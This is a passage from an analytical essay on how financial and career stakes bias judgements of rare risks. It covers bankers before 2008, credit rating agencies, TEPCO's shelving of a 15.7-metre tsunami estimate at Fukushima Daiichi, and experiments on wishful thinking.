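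The data do not really support such a definite conclusion. They record only what banks did, and a bank that saw the danger but expected a rescue would also have taken more risk during the boom and reduced it after the crash. The measure is also awkward, because a bank can raise its score by holding more cash, which would normally make it safer.

### Why the cautious lose business

Competition can remove bankers who see the danger. Suppose a bank believes there is a 2% chance each year of a shock that would wipe out 40% of its loans. To cover the expected loss, it must charge an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest, or $80 million a year on loans of $10 billion. A rival that ignores the shock can offer borrowers a lower rate and report the same profit. If no shock comes for 25 years, the rival will look better managed for all of that time.

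Herring returned to this problem in 2017 in *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*. He observes that a prudent lender can accept a rate it considers too low or leave the market, but it can't charge much more than its competitors. Competition works well in ordinary consumer lending because bad loans fail quickly, so a bank that misjudges its customers soon loses money. When losses come decades apart, competition instead rewards banks that misjudge the risk. High profits also attract new lenders. Between 1973 and 1980, an average of 66 institutions a year entered the market for international bank loans for the first time, and 70% of the banks in one survey named aggressive pricing by newcomers as a very important pressure on their margins.

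The same selection happens inside a bank. Loan officers bring in visible profits, while the staff who limit lending can point only to losses that have not happened. A chief executive who promoted people purely on results would therefore tend to promote optimists. Guttentag and Herring saw loan officers gaining influence in the 1970s, and Haldane describes risk managers becoming the "poor relation" before 2008.

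Herding also protects bankers' reputations. Herring quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that a "sound" banker is ruined "in a conventional way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him. A banker who stays out of a boom may look foolish for many years before being proved right.

If competition is the problem, a rule that binds every bank can help where warnings would not. From 2000, Spain's central bank made banks set aside reserves in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. A bank did not lose business to its Spanish rivals by obeying, because they had to obey too. Herring thinks the rule probably reduced the damage in Spain, but that regulators could not have anticipated losses on the scale that followed. They had to estimate the reserves from the most recent business cycle, which gave them only one observation. The rule also covered only banks, so other lenders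 could compete without following it.

### Mutually assured delusion

Disaster myopia would affect a banker who worked alone. Roland Bénabou's theory of mutually assured delusion explains how whole organisations can ignore bad news that everyone in them has seen. In his model, Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, each member of a group decides whether to carry on with a joint project, and later receives

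*U* = *θ*[*αe* + (1 − *α*)*ē*].

Here *e* is 1 if he carries on and 0 if he stops, and *ē* is the average of his colleagues' choices. The project's value, *θ*, is positive in good times and may be negative in bad times. *α* is the share of his outcome that depends on his own choice, and the rest depends on his colleagues. Carrying on also takes some effort.

While he waits for the outcome, he feels hope or dread about it. When bad news comes, he can accept it and stop in time, but then he has to live with the dread. He can also explain the news away and forget it, which lets him stay hopeful but keeps him putting effort into a bad project. Bénabou asks how colleagues' actions affect this choice.

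An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. If everyone carries on, each employee gains 10 from the project in good times and loses 10 in bad times. Half of each gain or loss depends on his own choice. Carrying on takes effort worth 2. While he waits, each expected unit of gain or loss also gives him 0.6 units of hope or dread. Good times had a 90% chance before any news arrived, but the news is now bad.

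| | He accepts the news and stops | He ignores the news and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues stop | 0 | −1 |
| Colleagues carry on | −8 | −7.2 |

If his colleagues stop, he does better to accept the news. Ignoring it would give him false hope worth 6, but he would lose 5 through his own choice and 2 in effort, a net loss of 1. If they carry on, he does better to ignore it. He loses 5 through their choices whatever he does, and accepting the news adds 3 in dread, for a total loss of 8. If he ignores it and joins them, he loses 10 plus 2 in effort, but hope offsets 4.8 of this, so his net loss is 7.2. His hope is weaker in this case because he knows that people in his firm, himself included, bury bad news, so he is only 90% sure that times are good.

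A bank employee joins his colleagues in denying bad news because their denial has made the truth worse, and so harder to face. He isn't copying them because they might know something, since everyone saw the same news. Denial spreads this way only when it harms others. If a bank goes on making ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, its employees' optimism still helps their colleagues, which makes the truth easier to bear, so denial tends to limit itself.

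In the harmful case, a group can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − *q*)(*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*<sub>L</sub>),

where *q* is the original chance of good times, and *θ*<sub>H</sub> and *θ*<sub>L</sub> are the project's values in good and bad times. The right-hand side is the damage that colleagues' delusions do to each member. In the example it is 5, against 2 on the left. The weight on hope and dread must also lie in a middle range, here between about 0.54 and 0.70. Below that range everyone faces the facts, and above it nobody does. Within the range, two firms with identical staff and identical news could behave in opposite ways, although the staff of the realistic firm would be better off.

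Bénabou also explains why subordinates take their beliefs from their leaders. A clerk can lose his job and pension because of a reckless chief executive, but the chief executive loses very little if a clerk works too hard on a doomed project. The clerk therefore has much more reason to dread the truth when his boss is deluded than his boss has when the clerk is deluded. In the model, both denial and realism spread from the leader to subordinates. Subordinates influence the leader only when they and the leader are all partly in denial.

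This makes dissent hard to organise in a crisis. A firm's members might gain from agreeing in advance to protect whistle-blowers, yet refuse to listen to one when bad news comes. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

The model shows that denial can spread among people who respond sensibly to their own feelings, but it can't show that this happened in the banks. Laboratory experiments do find that having a stake in an outcome distorts people's beliefs about it, though a laboratory differs from a trading floor. Bénabou's best evidence is a study of analysts at banks that issued mortgage securities. The analysts understood fairly well how the securities would perform if house prices fell, but they thought such a fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop nationwide. Their employers kept many of the securities and lost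 heavily.

Banks could also understate their risks more easily because market prices were seldom available to check their valuations. In 2007 only 18% of Bear Stearns' assets and 36% of Lehman's traded in active markets with readily available prices. The banks valued most of the rest with models, and used managers' best estimates for some of it.

### What insiders did with their own money

The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". If the people who worked with mortgage securities noticed these warnings, they should at least have protected themselves.

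Cheng and colleagues checked this with public property records. They used the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 to draw a sample of mid-level managers who issued or invested in securitised loans. They compared the managers' home purchases and sales with those of two other well-paid groups, stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not specialise in property.

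Between 2004 and 2006 the managers increased their exposure to housing more than the comparison groups did, particularly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. The difference was larger in southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. The managers did not sell before the crash, and their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups. Results were especially poor for managers at firms whose shares later did badly.

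These managers overpaid for their own holiday homes, which is good evidence against the idea that they knew a crash was coming and sold the securities anyway. A bonus might persuade a manager to deceive his customers, but it gives him no reason to overpay for a home. Large bonuses could explain why the managers bought holiday homes at all, but the stock analysts worked for similar firms and probably had good years too.

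Cheng and colleagues note that they could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere. They also note that the managers were not subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans failed first. In emails that came out in later lawsuits, people in the business called mortgage securities garbage. But a trader who thought that house prices would never fall across the whole country could know that a loan was bad and still expect the value of the house to cover it.

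The study also tests whether managers expected a crash soon, which is a stronger belief than thinking one was possible. A manager who thought there was a 5% chance of a crash each year could sensibly buy the house he wanted and go on collecting his bonus, although 5% a year would be an appalling risk to run with the world's financial system. Buying near the peak therefore shows that he did not expect a crash soon, but not that he thought the risk was small enough to impose on other people.

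It is unclear whether securitisation managers' stake in the housing boom caused their optimism, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose a career in mortgage securities. In a preliminary version of their study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real-estate lawyers did better with their own homes than securitisation managers did. The lawyers knew the property market but did not earn their living by packaging mortgages, which suggests that knowledge helped more when less income depended on the boom. The published version used other comparison groups, so this finding deserves less weight.

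The chief executives had far more at stake, and the evidence about them seems to conflict. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) found that bank chiefs did not reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis. They also found that the chiefs lost enormous sums on their shares, with no evidence that they had hedged them. Banks whose chiefs' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better than other banks, and possibly worse.

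Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) contrasted the two studies as rival views of whether pay caused the crisis.

Bank executives can fail to foresee a collapse and still profit from the risks that lead to it. For example, an executive might take out $150 million over eight years and lose another $500 million in shares when the bank collapses. He would still be very rich. The loss would suggest that he did not foresee the collapse, since he would otherwise have wanted to sell. But eight years of risk-taking could pay him well even if the bank failed in the ninth, so his pay could encourage him to take a risk without noticing how large it was.

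Keeping shares is weaker evidence of a chief executive's sincerity than buying a house is of a mid-level manager's. If a chief executive sells most of his stake, he has to disclose it, and investors may panic before he has finished. But ordinary employees could sell without alarming investors, and at Bear Stearns employees still owned about 30% of the company on its last day, and many lost their savings as well as their jobs.

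This evidence makes it unlikely that most people inside the banks expected the collapse and hid it. They seem to have known a good deal about bad loans but believed that a nationwide fall in house prices was too unlikely to plan for. They had little reason to examine that belief, since it also kept their bonuses coming.

### The rating agencies

Investors who could not examine thousands of mortgages relied on credit ratings, mostly from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The bank that issued a security chose and paid the agencies that rated it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received this rating in 2006.

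Ratings could have been too generous even if every analyst had been honest. Suppose a pool of mortgages will lose 6% of its value, and three agencies make independent estimates that are right on average but typically miss by about 2 percentage points. If the issuer hires the agency with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 4.3%. The harder a security is to value, the more the estimates differ and the more the issuer gains by shopping around, which gave banks a reason to make their securities complicated. The dam owner in the earlier example found a sincere auditor through the same kind of selection.

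Some analysts saw trouble. In December 2006 a Standard & Poor's employee wrote that he hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired" before "this house of cards falters". This one email may be gallows humour, and it doesn't show what his superiors thought. The company's later admissions are more informative. In 2015 Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states. It acknowledged that concern for its business with issuers had influenced when it updated one of its rating models, and that in 2007 it had kept confirming ratings although it expected to downgrade similar securities. The settlement contained no finding that it had broken the law.

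The case that this agency knowingly understated the risk is therefore stronger than the case against the typical banker who bought a second home. The agency could also carry on more easily because it earned fees from the securities without having to hold them. When they failed, it risked its reputation and some lawsuits, while the banks lost their capital. In 2010 Congress asked the SEC to study whether an independent body should assign agencies to securities, which would have stopped issuers from shopping for ratings. The SEC did not adopt such a system, and issuers generally still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

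## TEPCO and the tsunami estimate of 2008

Unlike most banks, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had calculated what a severe shock would do, in its case to Fukushima Daiichi, its nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Almost three years before a tsunami wrecked the plant, the company's managers had an estimate that a wave there could reach 15.7 metres. The reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

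### From the 2002 assessment to the disaster

TEPCO's previous estimate was 5.7 metres. According to the company's own reform statement, *Fundamental Policy for the Reform of TEPCO Nuclear Power Organization* (TEPCO, 2012), its tsunami specialists thought this cautious because the highest wave on record at the site, from the Chilean earthquake of 1960, had reached only 3.1 metres. TEPCO conceded in the same statement that tsunami records covered only a few centuries. By the rule of three, even 400 years without a giant wave are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 0.75%, or about 26% over a reactor's forty-year life.

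The 5.7-metre figure also depended on an assumption about where earthquakes start. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body, published a method for estimating tsunami heights. TEPCO applied it on the assumption that no major "tsunami earthquake", a kind that raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest, would occur off Fukushima. At the end of July 2002 a government panel on earthquake research concluded instead that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima.

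In *TEPCO and its governance*, the journalist Toshihiro Okuyama (2026) used trial records to reconstruct what the company did next. In 2006 the government revised its earthquake guidelines and asked utilities to check existing plants against them, including for very unlikely tsunamis. Around December 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers decided to adopt the panel's view. A TEPCO subsidiary calculated the tsunami height and reported 15.7 metres in the spring of 2008. The engineers began to study an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site.

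Their superiors disliked the estimate. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the deputy head of the department, later told prosecutors that he had thought it unrealistic to prepare for such a wave. His chief, Masao Yoshida, told a government inquiry that a wave was not a proper basis for design just because academics called it possible.

On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, then second in command of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to research the panel's assessment and to keep TEPCO's old estimate until the society reported. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, testified that he "lost heart". In 2009 his group proposed a team from several departments to plan countermeasures, which the company also rejected.

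TEPCO was supposed to finish checking its plants against the new guidelines by June 2009. It moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own authority, according to the parliamentary inquiry's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012).

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, and the water rose to about 14 metres above sea level. It flooded the emergency generators, the cooling pumps and much of the wiring. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. More than 22,600 were still displaced in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

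### What TEPCO stood to lose

A seawall big enough to stop a 15.7-metre wave would have been expensive. But Japanese regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's approved costs plus a return on its assets, so TEPCO's customers would probably have paid for much of the wall.

TEPCO had more reason to fear a shutdown. In July 2007 an earthquake had stopped all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its largest nuclear plant, and the company made its first annual loss in decades. If it announced that a tsunami could flood Fukushima Daiichi, people would ask why that plant was still running. TEPCO admitted in 2012 that it had feared that disclosing its tsunami studies might lead to an immediate shutdown.

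TEPCO also worried about lawsuits, because opponents of nuclear power could cite any new safety requirement as proof that the old ones had been inadequate. The National Diet of Japan's commission concluded that the threat to TEPCO's operations and to its position in court was enough to explain why the company fought new rules. According to the reform statement, TEPCO's risk management committee had discussed tsunamis only as a risk to the plant's licence.

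The disaster cost TEPCO far more than any of this. In 2022 a court put the damage at ¥13 trillion, roughly $95 billion at the time. But TEPCO could not pay for the disaster by itself, and the government took control of the company in 2012. The judgment-proof problem therefore applied even though Japanese law did not cap TEPCO's liability.

### Further study as a way to wait

It can make sense to study a danger before paying for a wall that may turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a wave that would do ¥13 trillion of damage. Three years of waiting then cost about ¥39 billion in expected damage. If research has an even chance of showing that a ¥100 billion wall is unnecessary, waiting saves ¥50 billion on average, so the company should wait. If the research has only a one in ten chance of showing this, waiting saves ¥10 billion, and the company should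 build now. (Only the ¥13 trillion is a real figure.)

Toshimichi Kaneto, one of the engineers, testified that he had been "pretty sure" the society would still predict a sizeable tsunami after the research, because he knew of no technical material that would overturn the panel's view. The group's manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw Muto's decision as "buying time". Both men gave their accounts after the disaster, when they had reason to say they had doubted the decision. But their group had asked for action again in 2009, which supports what they said.

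The case for waiting is much weaker when the precaution is cheap. Suppose watertight doors and some generators on higher ground would cost ¥5 billion and prevent half the damage. Going without them for three years would add about ¥19.5 billion in expected damage, while waiting for research could save at most the ¥5 billion. Even a manager who doubted the panel should therefore have bought the doors and generators while he waited.

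TEPCO bought no such equipment for Fukushima Daiichi in the 31 months between Muto's decision and the tsunami. Yet by the end of August 2012, less than 18 months after the disaster, it had put 14 power-supply trucks and two mobile gas turbine generators on high ground at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The company was under far more pressure by then, but the equipment was evidently not hard to get.

The National Diet of Japan's commission described TEPCO's alternative studies as delaying tactics. It also found that TEPCO justified doing nothing by citing calculations that made a large tsunami look improbable, yet objected that the method was too uncertain when someone proposed basing safety requirements on it.

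TEPCO had commissioned the 2008 calculation itself, so it was not avoiding information in the usual sense. Choosing further study let the company treat an unwelcome result as provisional. The choice was also safe for the managers personally, because a disaster was very unlikely during a delay of a few years.

### Why an improvement looked like a confession

For decades Japan's nuclear industry had assured the towns around its plants that a severe accident could not happen. If a company says this and then installs equipment for a severe accident, its neighbours can reasonably conclude that the equipment is unnecessary or the assurance was false. A company that had admitted to a risk of one in 10,000 a year could have said without contradicting itself that the new equipment would halve that risk.

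In its reform statement, TEPCO was unusually frank about why it stopped adding severe-accident measures after completing a set of them in 2002. It worried that new measures would make host towns suspect a problem with the existing plants and would strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. It also worried that courts would treat the measures as an admission that it had needed them all along, and that it might have to shut its reactors until the work was done.

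Putting a generator on a hill contradicts a promise of absolute safety about as plainly as building a giant seawall does, so a cheap precaution is about as embarrassing as an expensive one. This may be why TEPCO put off both kinds. The company also has more to take back with each year that it repeats its assurances. Unlike a promise that nothing can go wrong, DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if the evidence turned against them let it change course without admitting that it had misled anyone.

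Even after the disaster, TEPCO's old management reported in June 2012 that employees could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. Okuyama describes how Takafumi Anegawa, a nuclear engineer at the company, began a more self-critical account on his own initiative. The corporate affairs and planning departments fought it because admitting that the disaster was partly man-made would "sell out" former executives who might be sued. In October the reform task force conceded that TEPCO could have taken precautions, the first time the company had acknowledged that it could have avoided the crisis, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* (2012).

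By 2012 TEPCO had something to gain from confessing. The government owned most of its shares, outside monitors were watching it, and it needed to convince people that it had changed so that it could restart the reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. It may therefore have exaggerated how far its old attitudes were to blame. But the fears it described fit what it had done in 2008 and 2009, before it had these reasons to confess.

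### How the regulator came to depend on the industry

A regulator could have resolved TEPCO's dilemma by ordering every utility to prepare for larger tsunamis, since no company would then have had to admit voluntarily that its plants were vulnerable. But the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as America's Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and licensed reactors. The National Diet of Japan's commission called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

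The commission attributed this largely to a lack of expertise. NISA's officials knew less about reactors than the utilities did, so they asked the utilities about their intentions whenever a new rule was coming. For example, NISA told operators that they did not need to consider a loss of all electric power at a plant, because it was improbable, and then asked the operators to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this. A loss of power led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi.

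NISA also accepted the Society of Civil Engineers' tsunami method as a standard without checking whether it was valid. The commission found that the power companies had been improperly involved in choosing that method. When Muto referred the government panel's assessment to the society in 2008, the industry had already helped to write the society's existing standard. TEPCO had little reason to expect an unwelcome result, though neither the industry's involvement nor Muto's choice proves that the society's research would have been biased.

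Past assurances also constrained the regulators. They had approved the plants as safe, and residents had sued the government to cancel reactor licences, so a stricter rule might have helped the plaintiffs. NISA kept no records of its instructions to reconsider the tsunami defences and did not tell the public about them, so independent seismologists could not object.

Utilities in turn depended on the regulator, because they could excuse themselves by saying that they had met the government's standards. An independent inquiry that Okuyama cites thought this had weakened their own sense of responsibility. The parliamentary commission called the arrangement "collusion", but much of it could have come about without a deliberate bargain, because a regulator who asks the best-informed people for advice will usually be asking the industry.

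### The executives' defence

Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 assessment. The panel later graded parts of it as not very reliable, and the government's disaster council left it out of its tsunami planning. The 15.7-metre estimate also came close partly by coincidence, as Bailey Willis's forecast of the Long Beach earthquake had. The calculation assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8, while the real one was magnitude 9.0 and broke a much larger area of the fault. Hindsight makes it harder to remember that in 2008 this was one disputed estimate among many.

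Yoshida's career is some evidence that he was sincere. After dismissing the academics, he took charge of Fukushima Daiichi in 2010, and he was there when the tsunami struck. He probably would not have taken the job if he had expected a large tsunami soon. But as with the bankers who bought houses near the peak of the market, this does not show that he thought the danger was small enough to impose on others.

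The engineers below him kept their technical judgement but lost the argument, so it would be inaccurate to say that TEPCO as a whole deceived itself. In Bénabou's model, by contrast, subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' denial.

Their superiors' doubts may have been honest, but they did not justify what TEPCO did. A manager who gave the panel a one in five chance of being right could reasonably think it was probably wrong. He still had to protect the plant in case it was right, and he should have told the towns about the possibility. TEPCO understated the risk, even if its managers believed the 5.7 metre figure, because it continued to rely on that figure and kept the higher one from the public.

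### Divided courts

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel overruled them. Three former executives, including Muto and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, then stood trial for negligence, and the Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

TEPCO's shareholders initially won their lawsuit in July 2022, when the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion. According to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, the Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami.

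The 2019 and 2022 rulings differ partly because the two courts considered different precautions. The 2019 criminal case considered whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down until it was protected, and a disputed forecast may not be enough to require such a drastic step. The 2022 court thought that watertight buildings would have been enough. It accepted that asking the engineers' society for research was not unreasonable in itself, but faulted Muto for ordering no protection in the meantime. It is possible to agree with both courts, because a weaker warning can justify a less drastic precaution. The High Court's 2025 ruling is harder to reconcile with the 2022 ruling, because it rejected the claim that the executives had enough warning.

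In June 2022 the Supreme Court decided that the state was not liable (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered a seawall, TEPCO would have built it for the wave in the 2008 calculation. The real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction, so it would probably have flooded the site anyway. This argument is strong for the seawall but weaker for watertight doors. It also does little to show whether TEPCO was candid, because a firm can hide a danger it could not have prevented.

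Lower courts have followed that ruling. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine suits by evacuees, leaving in place judgments that held TEPCO liable but not the state. In September the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to some of 221 evacuees who had asked for ¥2.9 billion, and again cleared the state, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. In October the Tokyo District Court awarded 212 residents ¥63 million, or just under ¥300,000 each, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026). Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, so these awards do not show that TEPCO was negligent.

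### The plant that survived

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, blamed the disaster on Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. But another Japanese company had already done better at Onagawa, about 120 kilometres up the coast and closer to the earthquake's epicentre.

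Tohoku Electric Power built the Onagawa plant 14.8 metres above the sea. The company's early studies suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres, but Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president who served on the planning committee, insisted on building higher. In 2011 the tsunami there reached about 13 metres. The plant shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes sheltered in its gymnasium.

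Like TEPCO, Tohoku Electric was a profit-seeking regional monopoly, with the same regulator and liability law. If the wish for profit were enough to explain Fukushima Daiichi, Tohoku Electric should have built its Onagawa plant on low ground as well. Kurokawa's cultural explanation has the same problem, since Hirai was also Japanese and still questioned the estimate.

But the two companies made their decisions under different conditions. Tohoku Electric chose its height before it had built anything, when a higher site cost some money but contradicted no earlier promise. In 2008, TEPCO had six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi and decades of assurances to defend. It is therefore fairer to compare Tohoku Electric's decision with TEPCO's original choice of site. In the 1960s, TEPCO cut a bluff of about 35 metres down to 10, partly to save money on pumping seawater and partly to protect the reactors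 against earthquakes by setting them on firmer rock.

Memory may explain as much as incentives do. Tsunamis had killed thousands of people on the coast around Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, so planners there had little need of a calculation to take the danger seriously. Fukushima had no comparable disaster in living memory, so one would expect disaster myopia to produce a low estimate there.

Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground there by about a metre, which left the plant less than a metre above the water. If the tsunami had been slightly higher, Tohoku Electric might now be blamed for ignoring the chance of a 15-metre wave.

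The Tokai No. 2 plant, south of Fukushima, is a closer parallel to TEPCO's decision in 2008 because it was already running when its owner received a higher estimate. After Ibaraki Prefecture published new tsunami projections in 2007, the owner raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The work was almost finished when a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived. Water got in through an unsealed section and disabled one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. A utility with an operating plant could therefore act on an unwelcome estimate, at least when the wall was small. Publication also mattered, because Tokai's neighbours could have asked about the projections if the owner had done nothing, whereas Fukushima Daiichi's neighbours had never heard of TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate.

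## Experiments on how a stake changes judgement, research and news

Fukushima Daiichi and Tokai No. 2 had different owners, sites and waves to prepare for, so comparing them cannot show how much of TEPCO's inaction came from what it stood to lose. An experimenter can isolate the effect of a stake by giving everyone the same evidence and deciding at random who gains from which conclusion. If the groups then disagree consistently, the stake is the likely cause.

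### Judging one's own side

In the early 1990s George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they bargained for real money over a settlement. If they could not agree, a judge who had read the same papers set the award. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted the judge's award and could earn a bonus for coming close. The plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $14,500 more than the defendants'.

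One explanation is that the students read the papers looking for arguments and later remembered the ones that favoured their own side. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by telling some students which side they were on only after they had read the papers. In this group, the gap between predictions was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with $18,600 and 28% when students knew their side from the start. Much of the bias therefore arose while the students were reading, and an engineer employed by a dam's owner also knows his side before he reads the evidence.

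In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Mayraz used a task that left little room for selective reading. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of what were described as past wheat prices, but were actually adapted share prices, and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. Students labelled Farmers earned more if the later price was high, and those labelled Bakers earned more if it was low. In most sessions, each £1,000 difference in the price changed their earnings by £1. Both groups also received a bonus for accuracy.

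Farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than Bakers', excluding 13 students who admitted to shading their answers. Including them reduces the gap to £390. Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance, but they are small compared with the ordinary disagreement between students. Whether a student was a Farmer or a Baker explained only about 2% of the variation in predictions for the same chart.

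Mayraz also tested whether people can be paid to stop wishing. Some economists think that people balance the comfort of a hopeful belief against the cost of being wrong. In the best-known model of this kind, the gap between Farmers and Bakers is proportional to

*κσ*²/*α*,

where *κ* is how much each student has riding on the price, *σ*² is how uncertain the price is (its variance), and *α* is the size of the accuracy bonus. A bonus five times as large should cut the gap to a fifth.

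In Mayraz's own model nobody chooses how biased to be. If a person with nothing at stake would give an outcome *s* the probability *p*(*s*), a person who gains *f*(*s*) from it believes instead in a probability

*q*(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*)*e*<sup>*ψf*(*s*)</sup>,

where *ψ* measures how optimistic he is. When beliefs about the price follow a bell curve, this moves the average prediction by *ψκσ*². The bonus does not appear in this expression, so paying for accuracy should make no difference, while greater uncertainty should make the bias worse.

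The results fit the second model better. The gap was £298 with a maximum bonus of £1 and £645 with a maximum of £5. The increase may be due to chance, but the gap certainly did not fall to a fifth. The gap was also larger on the six charts that students felt least sure about, at £635, than on the other six, at £269. There was weaker evidence that more confident students were more biased. Still, £5 is a small reward, and a manager who could lose his career by being wrong might try harder than a student.

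### Auditors and advisers

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on auditors, whose profession requires them to be impartial. The 139 auditors, all from one of the four biggest American accounting firms, judged five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

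That difference is modest, but the auditors only had to imagine a client, and they had reason to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had the word "bias" in its title.

In a second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of a panel of experts' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers knew that their role might have affected them, but thought it had lowered their valuations by only about $0.1 million. Their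 average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

Some advisers received a flat fee, some received a payment that depended on the sale price, and some had a chance of more business from the client. These arrangements did not measurably change their private valuations, though with only about 19 advisers under each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In a further experiment, every adviser received a flat $9, and there was still a gap of about $5 million between the two sides, so having a client was enough to bias them.

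Changing only how an auditor is paid may therefore do little if the dam's owner is still his client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called the process "moral seduction" in an earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), and argued that professionals often do not know how far it has gone. Professionals may also be poor judges of the remedy. Loewenstein and colleagues found that physicians were biased against conflict-of-interest rules for their own profession and, according to Carnegie Mellon University, found a similar pattern among financial planners.

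### Studies that find no bias

*Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) tested whether a financial stake distorts belief even in a very simple task. A computer picked one of two urns, one holding five blue balls and three red, the other three blue and five red. The 222 participants, in London and Berlin, knew the starting odds and saw five draws from the chosen urn. After each draw they estimated how likely each urn was to be the chosen one. If both urns are equally likely at the start, one blue ball should raise the probability of the mostly blue urn to 62.5%. Some participants would receive £10 if the computer had picked one urn and 10 pence if it had picked the other.

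These participants responded to bad news about as strongly as to good news, and on average they came close to the mathematically correct answer. Hedging could have hidden a bias, because a cautious person with £10 depending on one urn might understate its chances so that he would earn more for accuracy if he lost the £10. Barron corrected for this, and the result did not change.

In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, Coutts compared how people handle news about their own abilities, their earnings, and things that do not matter to them. He found similar errors with all three kinds of news, which suggests that not every error comes from wishful thinking.

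More recent evidence points the other way. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2022, final version 2024), Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues paid more than 1,100 people to say which of two kinds of pattern was on their screen. One kind meant a possible electric shock or, in most of the experiments, a possible loss of money. People were worse at recognising that kind, even though misreading it could not prevent the shock or the loss. The effect was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

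These results probably differ because the evidence was more ambiguous in some experiments than in others. Barron's participants knew how much evidence each ball provided, so they had little room to interpret it. A price chart or a blurred pattern is much more open to interpretation, and in both Mayraz's and Engelmann's experiments the bias grew with the uncertainty. However, this explanation came after the results, and nobody has yet run all these tasks on the same people.

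Pride may matter as well. In a review of such experiments, Bénabou notes that people react too little to bad news about their own intelligence or looks, and that some even pay to avoid hearing it. Neither happens when experimenters assign ranks at random, so that a low rank doesn't reflect on the person. An engineer judging whether his own reactor is safe has both his salary and his pride at stake, so experiments in which participants guess about urns represent him poorly.

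### Sponsored research

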